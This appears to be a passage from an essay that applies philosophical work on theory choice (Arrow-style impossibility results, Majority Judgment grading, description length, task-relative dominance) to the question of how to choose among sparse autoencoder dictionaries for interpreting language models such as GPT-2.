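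Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, objects to the unrestricted domain, the requirement that a method work for every combination of rankings. He argues that if one theory is simpler than another, it could not have been otherwise, so a method need not also work for the reverse order. In a toy model with seven theories and two criteria, an unrestricted domain contains more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings, but at most 511 of them can occur. Okasha accepts that simplicity is probably fixed in this way, but replies that impossibility results also hold on many restricted domains. It was unknown whether an acceptable method exists when one ranking is fixed and the other is free. A partial result by John Weymark shows that one does when there are no ties, although any three theories then include a pair whose order is decided by a single criterion.

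This objection helps the defender of a combined ranking only a little. A dictionary's width is fixed, but its L0 and error depend on the network's input text, so the rankings of dictionaries by L0 and error can change with the text. Morreau also proves a related theorem that doesn't need an unrestricted domain. It concerns neutral methods, which treat two pairs of options alike if the criteria order them alike. If the available options include a trio for every possible pattern of rankings, a neutral method that respects weak Pareto must have a dictator. A general test for dictionaries ought to be neutral, and a large enough collection of dictionaries probably contains most of the patterns.

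### Grades instead of ranks

*Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) proposes using grades as a middle option between ranks and exact measurements. A scientist grades each theory on each criterion with the same scale, such as Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair and Poor. Infinitely many methods of combining these grades satisfy conditions similar to Arrow's, but only one, Majority Judgment, also satisfies a condition that limits the effect of mistaken grades. It ranks theories by their median grade and breaks ties by looking at the grades on either side of the median.

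Boyer-Kassem imagines an astronomer in about 1600 who grades Ptolemy's theory Good for accuracy, Good for consistency with accepted physics and Fair for simplicity. Copernicus's theory gets Good, Bad and Very Good on the same criteria. Both theories have a median grade of Good, and Ptolemy's wins the tie because its other two grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus's theory wins. Using grades avoids Arrow's result, but the scientist still has to choose how much weight to give each criterion.

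Coarse grades for dictionaries would usefully ignore tiny differences. BatchTopK's 72% and Matryoshka's 70% would probably get the same grade, and Matryoshka would rank higher on absorption. But somebody has to decide where each grade begins, and a boundary at 71% would separate the two.

The median also makes Majority Judgment a poor test of legitimacy. Suppose the criteria are sparsity, stability across training runs and reconstruction. The dictionary with no active latents gets Excellent, Excellent and Poor, so its median is Excellent, and it beats almost every useful dictionary. Requiring a passing grade on every criterion would exclude this dictionary, but that rule sets minimum standards instead of combining the criteria.

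Boyer-Kassem also allows a funder or teacher to leave two theories unranked when they excel on different criteria. Of these proposals, this comes closest to the idea of alternative perspectives. It applies to decisions that permit a split, such as dividing a budget, and doesn't imply that both theories are true.

### Bits as a common currency

Description length gives a less arbitrary way to weigh some of the criteria against each other. In the formula from Ayonrinde and colleagues, $L_0(B + \log_2 M)$, doubling the width adds one bit for each active latent, so nobody has to choose a weight for width.

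Error is harder to include. Ayonrinde and colleagues set a tolerance for error and pick the dictionary with the shortest message among those that meet it. The choice among the eight GPT-2 dictionaries then depends on the tolerance, and each of them is chosen at some tolerance. If the largest acceptable mean squared error is 3, the method picks the dictionary with 768 latents. At 2 it picks the one with 3,072, and at 1.2 the one with 98,304.

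Dennett's test removes the tolerance by making the sender list the exceptions too. Here, the sender would add a correction that turns the reconstruction into the real activation, to some fine precision. If the errors behave like Gaussian noise spread evenly over GPT-2's 768 dimensions, halving the squared error saves half a bit per dimension, or 384 bits. The results in bits per token, leaving out a constant that is the same for every dictionary, are:

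| Width | Message | Saving on the correction | Net length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 584 | 0 | 584 |
| 3,072 | 788 | 202 | 586 |
| 49,152 | 958 | 449 | 509 |
| 98,304 | 1,035 | 482 | 554 |

The other four dictionaries come to between 530 and 582 bits, so the one with 49,152 latents has the lowest total. This calculation is rough, but it shows how a common unit reduces the trade-off to a single number and so selects one dictionary from the family of perspectives. It also penalizes errors equally in every direction, including directions that the network ignores. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead allow a tolerance on the model's prediction loss, which would avoid this problem but would require choosing a threshold again.

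The calculation also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 directions as an example. At 7 bits per number, its dictionary takes about 134 million bits. Spread over 500 million tokens, that adds a negligible quarter of a bit or so per token, but over 100,000 tokens it would nearly double the message. How much a wide dictionary adds per token therefore depends partly on how much text the researcher wants to describe.

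The choice of code can also determine whether a correct dictionary needs fewer bits than an absorbing one. The parent feature is present on 25% of inputs, and its child is present on 5%, always with the parent. If the sender encodes each latent separately, the correct dictionary takes 1.10 bits per input and the absorbing one takes 1.01. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a hierarchical code, which encodes the child only when the parent is active. With this code, the correct dictionary takes 0.99 bits, fewer than the absorbing one.

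A similar code for the absorbing dictionary would first record whether either latent is active and then which one. That also takes 0.99 bits, because the two dictionaries carry the same information. They need the same number of bits under the best possible code, so a preference for either one has to come from restricting the code. Ayonrinde and colleagues restrict it by requiring independent additivity, which means that a reader can understand each latent, or each small tree of related latents, separately from the rest. This is a sensible requirement for explanations, but it is about what people can understand, and the number of bits alone doesn't justify it.

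*Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* gives another reason to prefer description length. When two equally large sets of latents reconstruct an activation equally well, they have the same L0 but usually different description lengths, because unusual latent values take more bits to send than common ones. The post therefore recommends replacing the sparsity–accuracy frontier with a frontier of description length against accuracy. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) makes minimum description length one of the foundations of a general mathematical framework for explaining networks.

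Description length, measured in bits, can combine sparsity, width and, with some assumptions, error into one number. It doesn't measure whether a latent has gaps like the one at "short", or whether changing the latent edits one fact and leaves others alone. Three members of the SAEBench team explored an evaluation based on description length, but it is not one of SAEBench's eight metrics.

### Dominance for a purpose

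The remaining option is to fix a task and use only the criteria that matter for it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues present SAEBench partly as a way to choose the best SAE for a particular task, and they advise comparing methods on the target metric over a range of L0s, which fits this approach. By this standard, Matryoshka SAEs are better than BatchTopK SAEs for tracking a word's first letter but worse for reconstructing activations accurately.

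Dominance can rule out more dictionaries when fewer criteria are applied at once. Suppose each of SAEBench's eight metrics defines a task, and for each task we compare 200 dictionaries on L0 and that metric. If the rankings are unrelated, about 6 dictionaries are undominated on each task, so on average no more than 47 pass for at least one task. If we applied all nine criteria at once, 168 would pass.

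This version of the necessity claim is plausible. If B is at least as good as D on everything a task requires, and better on at least one requirement, a person with that task has no reason to choose D. The claim is modest, because D may still be the best choice for someone with a different task. To be sufficient, the test also needs a minimum standard, since the best SAE for a task can be worse than a method that doesn't use SAEs.

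The list of tasks also needs a limit. Any dictionary is unbeatable at reproducing its own latents, so if every task counts, every dictionary is legitimate for something. A defender can exclude contrived tasks by requiring that researchers have an independent reason to care about the result. This seems reasonable, but it makes legitimacy depend partly on researchers' interests.

People choose the task, but which dictionary does best at it depends on the network, so the answer is objective once the task is chosen. A realist can therefore accept judging perspectives by their usefulness for a task, just as a realist about geography can accept that hikers and drivers need different maps.

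But an objective measure of performance may not show how the network works. A latent can detect positive reviews because it responds to words that often appear in them, even if the network never uses that latent's direction. SAEs with nearly random directions did about as well as trained ones at editing facts. Success on tasks like these mostly shows that a dictionary is useful. Other tasks, such as predicting how the network will respond to untried changes, depend more on getting the network's own structure right. A realist would have much better evidence if a dictionary clearly beat simple baselines on those tasks.

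Okasha describes a similar distinction drawn by the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who held that accuracy is an end in itself, while a theory's other virtues are valuable only as signs of accuracy. A realist about dictionaries could sort the metrics the same way, by asking whether a good score on each makes it more likely that the latents match something the network uses. Low L0 would count in a dictionary's favor only if the network's features are sparse, and easy-to-read latents only if those features are easy to read.

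The comparison with scientific theories also shows the limit of any method of combining criteria. Kuhn claimed that two astronomers could rationally prefer different theories, not that the planets moved in both ways. Similarly, two researchers can have good reasons to choose different dictionaries even if only one describes what the network computes.
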